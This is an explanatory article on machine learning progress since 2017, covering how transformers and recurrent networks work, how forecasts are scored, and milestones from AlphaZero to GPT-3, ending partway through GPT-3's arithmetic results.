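# Machine learning progress since 2017: the transformer, the milestones and the forecasts

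## Deep learning in 2017 and how progress and forecasts are measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out how to do a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. By early 2017 deep learning systems were very good at some narrow tasks, such as sorting photographs into categories and playing the board game Go, but none could hold a sensible conversation or write a working program. In June 2017 researchers at Google published a new network design, the transformer. By late 2026 deep learning systems were proving famous open conjectures.

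That history raises three questions: what happened, how much of it was due to the transformer and how much to bigger computers, more data and other ideas, and whether experts saw it coming. Judging a forecast from 2016 or 2017 fairly requires knowing what evidence was available to its author at the time.

### Networks, loss and compute

A neural network is a long formula that turns numbers into other numbers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and the network has to map that list to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted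 during training. They start out random, so the network's first answers are useless.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The training program works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts all the parameters accordingly, and repeats this over many examples. For a network that predicts the next word of a text, the usual loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If $p$ were always one in four, the loss would be 1.39. Researchers often report the exponential of this loss, called the perplexity, which would be 4 in this example, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words. Since a network can lower its loss by memorising the examples, developers hold back some data as a test set and measure performance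 on that.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, estimated that training Google's 2016 English-to-French translation network took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

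A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring, which lets researchers compare systems from different groups and years. However, a system can score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. In mid-2017 the best program on SQuAD, a test with questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, scored 84.7%, close to the 91.2% that people scored. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) tested sixteen programs on paragraphs with added sentences that shared words with the question but did not answer it. Their average score fell from 75% to 36%, which showed that they relied heavily on matching words.

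### What worked by early 2017

The boom in deep learning dates from 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label on about 15% of the images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best entries had an error rate below 4%. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, using neural networks to propose moves and judge positions.

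Speech recognition was close to human accuracy, though researchers disputed how close. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that Microsoft's system got 5.8% of words wrong on recorded telephone calls between strangers, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. In March 2017 a team at IBM set a new record on the same task but denied that machines had reached parity. Their paper, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), reported that expert transcribers told to do a high-quality job made fewer errors than Microsoft's figure for humans. Whether a system has reached "human level" depends on which humans it is compared with and how hard they try, and this ambiguity affects many later milestones.

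Machine translation had just switched to neural networks. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described a network that made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's existing product, which translated phrase by phrase. Human judges compared the two on isolated, simple sentences, so the figure may not hold for long or difficult ones.

Recurrent networks were the standard tool for processing sentences. Unlike images and Go boards, sentences don't have a fixed size, and the meaning of one word can depend on another far from it.

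### How a recurrent network reads a sentence

A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and carries along a list of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory of everything so far. In symbols,

$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_e e_t + b).$$

Here $e_t$ is the current word coded as a list of numbers, $h_{t-1}$ is the memory after the previous word, and $h_t$ is the updated memory. The parameters $W_h$, $W_e$ and $b$ are the same at every step, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. To predict the next word, the network uses $h_t$ to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

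Recurrent networks have difficulty connecting words that are far apart. In *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017), one of the transformer's inventors, illustrates this with a sentence that begins "I arrived at the bank after crossing the" and ends in either "road" or "river". A recurrent network can connect "bank" with "river" only by carrying "bank" through every word in between, and the connection is harder to learn when there are more steps, because the influence of an early word on a later state is a product of one factor per step. If every factor is 0.8, about a tenth of the influence remains after ten steps and about one part in 70,000 after fifty. If every factor is 1.2, the influence grows about nine-thousandfold over fifty steps and training becomes unstable. Hanada puts the useful memory of a plain recurrent network at around ten steps.

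The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and eases the problem with a second list of numbers, the cell state:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t.$$

The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ hold values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each word. A forget gate value close to 1 keeps nearly all of the old entry, and an input gate value close to 1 adds nearly all of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 60% of an entry is left after fifty steps. The list still has a limited number of entries, and everything the network needs to remember has to fit into them.

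*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested how much a trained LSTM remembered by altering the text before each word it had to predict. Removing everything more than about 200 tokens back (a token is a word or part of one) hardly changed the perplexity. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing them with random words made the predictions worse. So the network kept something like the topic of the distant text but lost who did what to whom. The training texts were small, at most about two million tokens, and a larger collection might have produced a somewhat better memory.

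In translation, the limit showed up as a bottleneck. Translation systems usually used two recurrent networks, an encoder that compressed the source sentence into one list of numbers and a decoder that wrote the translation from that list. The list was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) gave such a system a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The system's French translation made the right depend on his state of health.

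Their remedy was attention, in which the encoder keeps a separate state for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder scores every source word, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the states. Attention raised the BLEU score, which measures a translation's overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, from 17.8 to 26.8, and quality no longer dropped on sentences of fifty words or more. The older phrase-based method still scored 33.3 on the full test, partly because the neural system's vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words of each language. Bahdanau and colleagues used a simpler relative of the LSTM. Google's 2016 system combined attention with LSTMs, using eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder.

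Adding attention to recurrent networks did not make them faster. The processors used for deep learning are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. During training the whole sentence is available from the start, but a recurrent network cannot compute its state at the thirtieth word until it has computed its state at the twenty-ninth. Developers processed many sentences in parallel, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that long sequences take up more memory, so fewer fit at once. Wu and colleagues spread the layers over eight processors, so that the second layer could start on the first word while the first layer processed the second word. Layers that read the sentence in both directions would have helped the encoder, but each one forces the next layer to wait until the whole sentence has been processed, so the team used only one.

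In 2025, eight years after the transformer, *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues) showed how to train large recurrent networks without computing their states one after another. The method treats all the states of a sentence as unknowns in one system of equations, guesses them all together and corrects the guesses in parallel. Three rounds of correction were enough. With modified LSTMs and custom software, the team trained networks of 7 billion parameters whose perplexity was comparable to that of transformers of similar size. In 2017, anyone who wanted to train a much larger language network still had to pay for the time it took to compute the states in sequence.

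### What language systems could not do

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained an LSTM on 62 million sentences from film subtitles to produce the next line of dialogue. Its replies were fluent. They correctly gave a cat four legs and two plus two as four, but gave a spider three legs and ten minus two as "seventy-two". The model replied that it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, and that it was a doctor when asked what it did. Adding attention did not noticeably improve its perplexity, perhaps because it had only the preceding line to attend to.

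Pronouns were another weak point. If John takes a water bottle out of his backpack "so that it would be lighter", "it" means the backpack. With "handy" in place of "lighter", "it" means the bottle. Pairs like this are called Winograd schemas, and solving them seems to take common sense, in this case about weight and containers. In the first round of a 2016 contest, which consisted of similar pronoun problems, the best of six programs got 58% right after a correction for a formatting fault, while people got more than 90% (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*). Commercial products had the same weakness. Translating "it" into French requires knowing the gender of the noun it stands for. Uszkoreit gave two sentences about an animal and a street, and in August 2017 Google Translate could not get both right.

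The most lopsided result came from LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels whose last word people can guess after reading the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. In one, a woman explains to a man where the shutter is, and he nods and takes the "camera", which is the word to be guessed. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) reports that an LSTM guessed 0% of these words, against 21.9% on ordinary passages from the same novels. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage would have scored 7%. A memory network, which has a form of attention built in, also got 0%, though the researchers did not try adding attention to the LSTM. The zeros overstate the weakness, because the researchers had thrown out every passage that simpler language models found easy, but two people in a row had correctly guessed the last word of every passage that remained.

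### How to score a forecast

In April 2011 the language researcher Ed Hovy remarked that a smart graduate student could solve problems like Winograd schemas, given the right resources. A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, proved him right in May 2019 with the first program to do much better than chance. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount this in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. But Hovy gave no date or probability, so his remark can't be scored as a forecast.

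A single date doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Two people may both say 2040 when one means "almost certainly between 2035 and 2045" and the other "some time this century, if ever". A probability for a single deadline has a different defect, because an event that happens a week late counts as a miss. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends a probability distribution, a curve that gives the chance of the event having happened by each date. In its survey of machine learning researchers, which followed up one from 2016, some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of machines that could do nearly all human jobs. The survey team then fitted a curve to each person's three answers. This kind of curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that the event may never happen.

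The 10% and 90% years enclose an 80% interval. A 90% interval usually runs from the 5% year to the 95% year, and a forecaster who gives many of them should see about nine in ten outcomes fall inside. This is one form of calibration. Similarly, about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. One outcome outside a 90% interval proves little, but five out of ten are a sign of overconfidence. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

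The Brier score rewards both calibration and boldness. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose that in early 2017 two people each estimated the chance that a program would score above 90% on the standard collection of Winograd schemas by the end of 2018, and by the end of 2019. Kocijan and colleagues report that a program reached 90.1% in November 2019, so the outcome is 0 for the first date and 1 for the second.

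| Forecaster | By end of 2018 | Squared gap | By end of 2019 | Squared gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | 0.0025 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Moderate | 30% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The sceptic was almost perfect about 2018 but still did worse than someone who knew nothing, because squaring the errors penalises a confident mistake heavily. Squaring also gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A person who believes that an event has a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.33 by claiming 90%.

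Two questions are far too few to rank forecasters, and these two provide less evidence than two unrelated questions would, because they concern the same test and one good idea could settle both. AI forecasts have this problem on a large scale. If the whole field moves faster than someone expected, that person will miss on dozens of questions for the same reason. A poor score on forty AI questions from the same few years is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than a poor score on forty unrelated questions.

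## How the transformer works and why it suited large-scale training

The transformer keeps the attention mechanism that Bahdanau and colleagues added to a recurrent network in 2014, but drops the recurrent network. Eight researchers developed it at Google, and a footnote in the paper by Vaswani and colleagues describes their contributions. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, in which attention links the words of a sentence to one another. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the attention formula, the use of several attention "heads" and the method of marking word order. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the paper's smaller "base" model.

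### From words to vectors

The model first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries for English and German. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 512 numbers learned during training. A sentence of $n$ tokens becomes a table with $n$ rows and 512 columns, and every layer turns this table into a new one of the same shape.

Attention by itself ignores word order. It computes weighted averages, and an average stays the same when its terms change places, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give "bites" the same new vector. The textbook chapter *Attention* terms this order blindness. The 2017 remedy was to add a second vector to each embedding, one that depends only on the token's position:

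$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right).$$

Each sine and cosine pair behaves like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand goes round once every 6.3 positions and the slowest about once every 60,000, and the 256 hands together identify the position. Moving five positions along turns any given hand by the same angle wherever the move starts, and the team expected this to help the network learn relative positions. Position vectors learned from data worked about as well, with a difference of 0.1 BLEU. *Everything in its right place* (Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas, 2026) notes that most current models rotate the queries and keys (explained below) instead of adding anything to the embeddings. The match between two tokens then depends on the distance between them.

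### Attention by hand

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the token's query, key and value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A larger dot product means a closer match. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The token's new vector is the average of all the values with these weights. For all tokens together,

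$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The product $QK^T$ contains the dot product of every query with every key.

For example, suppose three tokens each have a key with two entries and, to keep the arithmetic short, a value that is a single number. The token being updated has the query (1, 0).

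| Key | Value | Dot product | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 |
| (0, 1) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1) | 60 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 |

The output is 0.40 × 10 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.40 × 60, or about 32. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the token with the value 20 contributes even though its key does not match the query at all.

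Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. If the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. The base model used $d = 64$, so a typical score would be around 8 or −8. If one key scored 8 and another scored 0, the softmax would give the first about 3,000 times the weight of the second. A small change in the scores would then hardly alter the output, so training would get almost no indication of which way to adjust the parameters. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ reduces the scores to 1 and 0 and the ratio of the weights to about 2.7.

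Bahdanau and colleagues had scored each pair of words with a small neural network, which does not have this problem. Vaswani and colleagues preferred dot products because computers can calculate them all in one matrix multiplication, for which fast software already existed.

Attention connects distant words directly. Uszkoreit reported that Google's English-to-French transformer connected "bank" and "river" in a single step. The same model correctly translated both sentences about the animal and the street, which Google Translate had failed to do. When processing "it" in each sentence, one of the model's layers put the most weight on the noun that "it" stood for. These weights show where one attention head got its information, which is only part of how the network reached its translation.

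### Heads, feed-forward layers and residual connections

If the model has to combine one kind of information from a noun with another from a verb to represent a pronoun, a single weighted average blurs the two. The transformer therefore runs eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and uses queries, keys and values of 64 entries. The layer joins the eight outputs into one vector of 512 entries and multiplies it by a further matrix. Eight small heads take about as much computation as one large head. In the team's tests, a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 very small heads also did slightly worse. Some heads seemed to perform recognisable functions. Two linked "its" to the noun it referred to, and several linked "making" to "more difficult" later in the sentence.

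After attention, each token's vector passes through a small network of its own, the feed-forward layer:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2.$$

In the original transformer, the feed-forward network expands each token's 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero and compresses the result back to 512. It applies the same matrices to every token and passes no information between tokens. It holds about 2.1 million of the 3.1 million weights in each encoder layer.

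The attention and feed-forward parts each add their result to their input instead of replacing it. If $x$ is the input vector and $f(x)$ is the result, the output is $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + f(x))$. The addition is called a residual connection, and researchers had already used it to train very deep image classifiers. It gives each layer's input a direct route to the next layer, so early layers still receive a usable training signal when the network has many layers. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size, which makes training more stable.

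The 2017 model stacked six such layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. A version with two layers in each scored 2.1 BLEU lower.

### Encoders, decoders and the mask

Like earlier translation systems, the original transformer has an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, every token attends to every other token, before or after it. Each decoder layer has an additional attention step in which the queries come from the translation so far and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. This step serves the same purpose as the attention that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced.

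The decoder has to predict the next token, so during training it must not have access to that token. A mask blocks access by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight. If the query in the worked example belonged to the second token, the mask would remove the third. The other two weights would rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and the output would be about 13 instead of 32.

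Because the mask hides later tokens, a decoder can learn from every position of a text at once. Given a passage of 1,000 tokens, it predicts each token from the ones before it in a single pass, and the training program adjusts the model using about a thousand predictions together. Writing new text is slower because the decoder has to produce a token, add it to the text and run again for the next one.

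Later developers often used only the encoder or only the decoder. Encoders, as in Google's BERT, suit tasks such as classifying a complete text, while decoders, as in OpenAI's GPT models, continue whatever text they are given. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, attributes the field's shift from encoders to decoders to the decoders' ability to generate text. In theory, an encoder can recognise some patterns that a decoder cannot recognise if it has to answer immediately.

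### Why it ran fast on graphics chips

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with recurrence and with convolution, a method from image recognition that computes each token's new vector from a window of $k$ neighbouring tokens. In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of each token's vector. The entries show how each quantity grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Layer type | Arithmetic per layer | Steps that must run one after another | Longest path between two tokens |
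|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 d$ | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional | $k n d^2$ | constant | $\log_k n$ |
| Self-attention within a window of $r$ tokens | $r n d$ | constant | $n/r$ |

The path length is the number of steps information takes to get from one token to another. For convolution, it grows logarithmically only if the windows have gaps that widen from layer to layer. With ordinary windows, the number of layers needed grows like $n/k$.

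For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 entries, the arithmetic column gives about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for recurrence. This overstates the difference, because a transformer layer also includes the feed-forward part, whose number of operations grows like that of a recurrent layer. The reduction in sequential steps accounts for more of the speed. A recurrent layer needs 50 steps for that sentence, while a self-attention layer compares all 50 tokens with each other in one matrix multiplication per head, and the heads run at the same time. Graphics chips work best on large matrix multiplications. In the 2017 experiments, one machine with eight chips processed about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens every 0.4 seconds. According to Uszkoreit, training was up to ten times faster overall.

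The drawback of self-attention is that its computation grows with $n^2$, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of query-key pairs. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs per head in each layer. A text of 256,000 tokens, which Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of a modern model's limit, has about 66 billion, or half that with a mask. A decoder also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens as it writes, so its memory use grows with the text, whereas an LSTM's stays the same. This hardly mattered for translation in 2017, because sentences were much shorter than 512 tokens, the length at which $n^2 d$ overtakes $n d^2$. "Attention Is All You Need" suggested restricting attention to a window for longer inputs, though this would make the paths between tokens longer.

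### The translation results

The team tested the transformer on two standard translation datasets, one with 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and the other with 36 million English-French pairs. The base model had 65 million parameters and took 12 hours to train on eight NVIDIA P100 graphics chips. The "big" model had 213 million parameters and took three and a half days on the same machine. The table lists BLEU scores and the paper's estimates of training compute. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks.

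| System | German BLEU | German FLOP | French BLEU | French FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts, also from Google | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
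| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result was the clearer win. The base model beat every earlier system, including the ensembles, with about a seventh of the compute of Google's 2016 network. In French, the base model scored below every other system in the table, and the big model's margin depends on the version of the paper. The later version's table and abstract give the big model's score as 41.8, but the text gives 41.0. The abstract in the conference's record gives 41.1 for French and 27.5 for German. A French score of 41.0 or 41.1 would still beat every individual network with a fifth of the compute or less, but would fall just short of the ensemble.

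The team estimated the compute figures by multiplying training time by the number of chips and by an assumed speed for each type of chip. The figures therefore include any time the chips spent waiting, which makes them a fair measure of the resources used in training but a less exact measure of the arithmetic performed.

The comparison also cannot show how much of the gain came from the architecture, because the systems differed in other ways. The transformer's training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to discourage memorising. Removing dropout lowered the base model's score on the development data by 1.2 BLEU, more than cutting its eight attention heads to one did. To separate the effects of architecture and training method, researchers later trained different architectures in the same way.

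The team tested the transformer on one other task, splitting English sentences into nested phrases, for which linguists and programmers had built specialised systems over decades. A four-layer transformer trained on 40,000 sentences scored 91.3 out of 100, against 91.7 for the best system trained on the same data. With 17 million additional sentences it reached 92.7, behind two earlier systems at 93.0 and 93.3. The team had hardly adjusted the model for this task, so the result was early evidence that the design was useful beyond translation.

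### What the inventors expected

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) claims better translations and much faster training. In its conclusion, the team planned to apply the transformer to images, audio and video, study restricted attention, and make generating output less sequential. According to Uszkoreit, work on images and video had begun by August 2017. Neither the paper nor Google's announcement mentions a system that could hold a conversation, write programs or prove theorems, and neither gives dates or probabilities for future progress.

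Seven of the eight inventors discussed the paper at a conference in March 2024. According to NVIDIA, the chip maker that hosted the event, Aidan Gomez said that the ambition to handle every type of data "was there on day zero". The plans published in 2017 support his claim for images, audio and video. Llion Jones recalled that the title came about after the team began removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get and found, to their surprise, that it got better.

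Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces the current boom to Dzmitry Bahdanau, the inventor of the attention mechanism, who was a 23-year-old intern in Montreal in 2014. He doubted that neural networks could reach anything like human-level intelligence, although his supervisor Yoshua Bengio and his colleague Kyunghyun Cho believed in them.

Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, compared recurrent networks to steam engines and transformers to internal combustion. "We could have done the industrial revolution on the steam engine", he said in 2024, but it would have been "a pain". On that view, the transformer made progress cheaper and faster but wasn't strictly necessary. His opinion is informed, but he has a stake in the matter, and his comparison doesn't indicate whether progress without the transformer would have taken two more years or twenty.

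Several of the inventors now want a successor. Gomez said in 2024 that the world needed something better than the transformer. Uszkoreit wanted models that use more computation on hard problems than on easy ones. In October 2025, according to VentureBeat, Jones told an audience in San Francisco that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and had drastically cut the time he spent on them. He argued that money and competition had narrowed research to variations on one design. He compared this to the period before 2017, when researchers kept refining recurrent networks that were about to become obsolete. Jones co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that works on alternatives, so he has an interest in this argument.

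Jones's criticism is narrower than the headlines suggested. According to MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), he said in March 2026 that he had not become "anti-Transformer" and that transformer research was still producing major advances, especially in programs that write software. He named two unsolved problems. A self-driving car needs perhaps a million times as much data as a 16-year-old needs to learn to drive, and it cannot learn in California and then drive in Paris, as a person can. Neither problem is clearly caused by the transformer, since other neural networks also need a lot of data.

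### What the design gives up

A recurrent network performs more sequential steps on longer inputs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of sequential steps on ten tokens as on ten thousand. That makes it fast, but some problems seem to require a long chain of steps, each depending on the last.

Suppose someone repeatedly swaps two cups in a row of five and asks for the final order. A program that stores the current order and updates it after each swap can follow a list of swaps of any length. It needs only 120 memory states, one for each order of the cups. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, a 2024 paper on such tasks, uses an abstract version of this problem, the composition of permutations of five objects. Most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve it for lists of every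 length.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) connected transformers to threshold circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It includes counting and ordinary arithmetic.

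The proof assumes that each number inside the transformer has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This is enough to store a token's position but not to pack the whole input into one vector. Under this assumption, threshold circuits of fixed depth can do the sums, products and averages in each layer. The number of layers is also fixed, so joining their circuits gives a circuit of fixed depth. A transformer that answers immediately can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.

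If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time, such a transformer must fail on some problems in P. One example is deciding whether a conclusion follows from a long list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Whether TC⁰ and P differ was still unknown in August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, though nearly all theorists expect they do.

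Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer must have similar limits. If they are right, the parallelism that made large-scale training affordable also restricts what the trained network can compute in one pass. They added that this restriction might help by leaving fewer wrong solutions for training to find, but they had no evidence for this.

The theorem concerns exact answers on inputs that grow without limit, so it implies little about inputs of ordinary size. A transformer with enough layers can do well on quite long inputs. For the cups, a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. The theorem also does not cover a decoder that reads its own output before answering, and this exception turned out to be very important.

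A decoder can write down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the cups problem, it can write the current order after each swap, so the next pass only has to apply one swap to the last order written, which is easy for a network of fixed depth. The text serves as memory, a role that the recurrent state played in earlier networks.

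How much this helps depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the following for an input of $n$ tokens:

| Steps written before answering | What the decoder can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Everything a machine with a fixed number of memory states can solve, including the cups |
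| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results in the last two rows rely on an idealised form of attention and a slight change to layer normalisation. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them. A number of steps considered reasonable in theory, such as $n^3$, could also require far too much computation with a large model.

Experiments from before these proofs fit the idea that writing out the steps itself helps. The 2024 paper on serial problems notes that language models did better when the prompt told them to think step by step, with no worked examples, and that even examples containing wrong reasoning helped. Neither result would be likely if the benefit came only from the information in the examples. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most large language models now write out intermediate steps.

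Having a model write out its reasoning steps brings back some of the sequential processing that the transformer had eliminated. The mask lets a decoder learn in parallel from all the steps already in its training text. But a model has to generate its own steps one token at a time, so a problem that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10,000 passes in a row. This applies both when the model answers questions and when it learns from its own attempts during training.

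## The record of milestones from 2017 to 2026

The transformer came to dominate language research within about two years of June 2017. But most of the systems that drew wide press coverage in those years played games, and none of the three best known was purely a transformer.

### Games and pretraining, 2017 to 2019

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, whereas AlphaZero received only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and learned by playing against itself. Training for chess took nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its strength came from better selection of which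 moves to examine. Its network was convolutional, which suits board games because the same local patterns can appear anywhere on the board.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five compete for most of an hour and see only part of the map. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. It had trained for ten months on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Each of its five players used an LSTM with a memory of 4,096 numbers, showing that a recurrent network could handle long games with enough training. OpenAI then opened the system to the public, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

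DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game with hundreds of units, and by October 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Its network used a transformer to process the list of units on the map and an LSTM to keep track of the game over time. AlphaStar started by imitating human games and then improved by playing against copies of itself.

Language systems improved through pretraining, in which a network learns to predict words in a large collection of text before training briefly on a particular task. The first big gains came from LSTMs such as ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, which set records on six language tasks in February 2018. In June, OpenAI published GPT, a transformer decoder with 117 million parameters. After pretraining on about 7,000 unpublished books, it beat the best previous result on nine of twelve tasks.

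Google's BERT followed in October 2018. BERT is an encoder, which processes the whole text at once, so Google trained it by hiding 15% of the tokens and having it fill them in. On the SQuAD reading test, an ensemble of BERT models scored 93.2%, two points above the human score. A year later Google was using BERT for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on eight million web pages. OpenAI tested it without training it on the individual tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word in passages from novels, GPT-2 got 63% right once the researchers had ruled out very common words as answers. An LSTM had scored 0% in 2016. GPT-2 could also continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI held back the full model until November, citing the risk of misuse.

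### GPT-3, proteins, pictures and code, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3, published in May 2020, kept GPT-2's basic design but had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. It could pick up much more from examples in its prompt than earlier models could. A user could type a few English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, and the model would continue the pattern. The examples didn't change its parameters. They affected the answer only through the computation on the text, in which attention can link the new word to the earlier pairs.

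OpenAI's arithmetic tests show what the examples did and where they stopped helping. The table lists the percentage of sums that GPT-3 got right.

| Task | No examples | One example | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |

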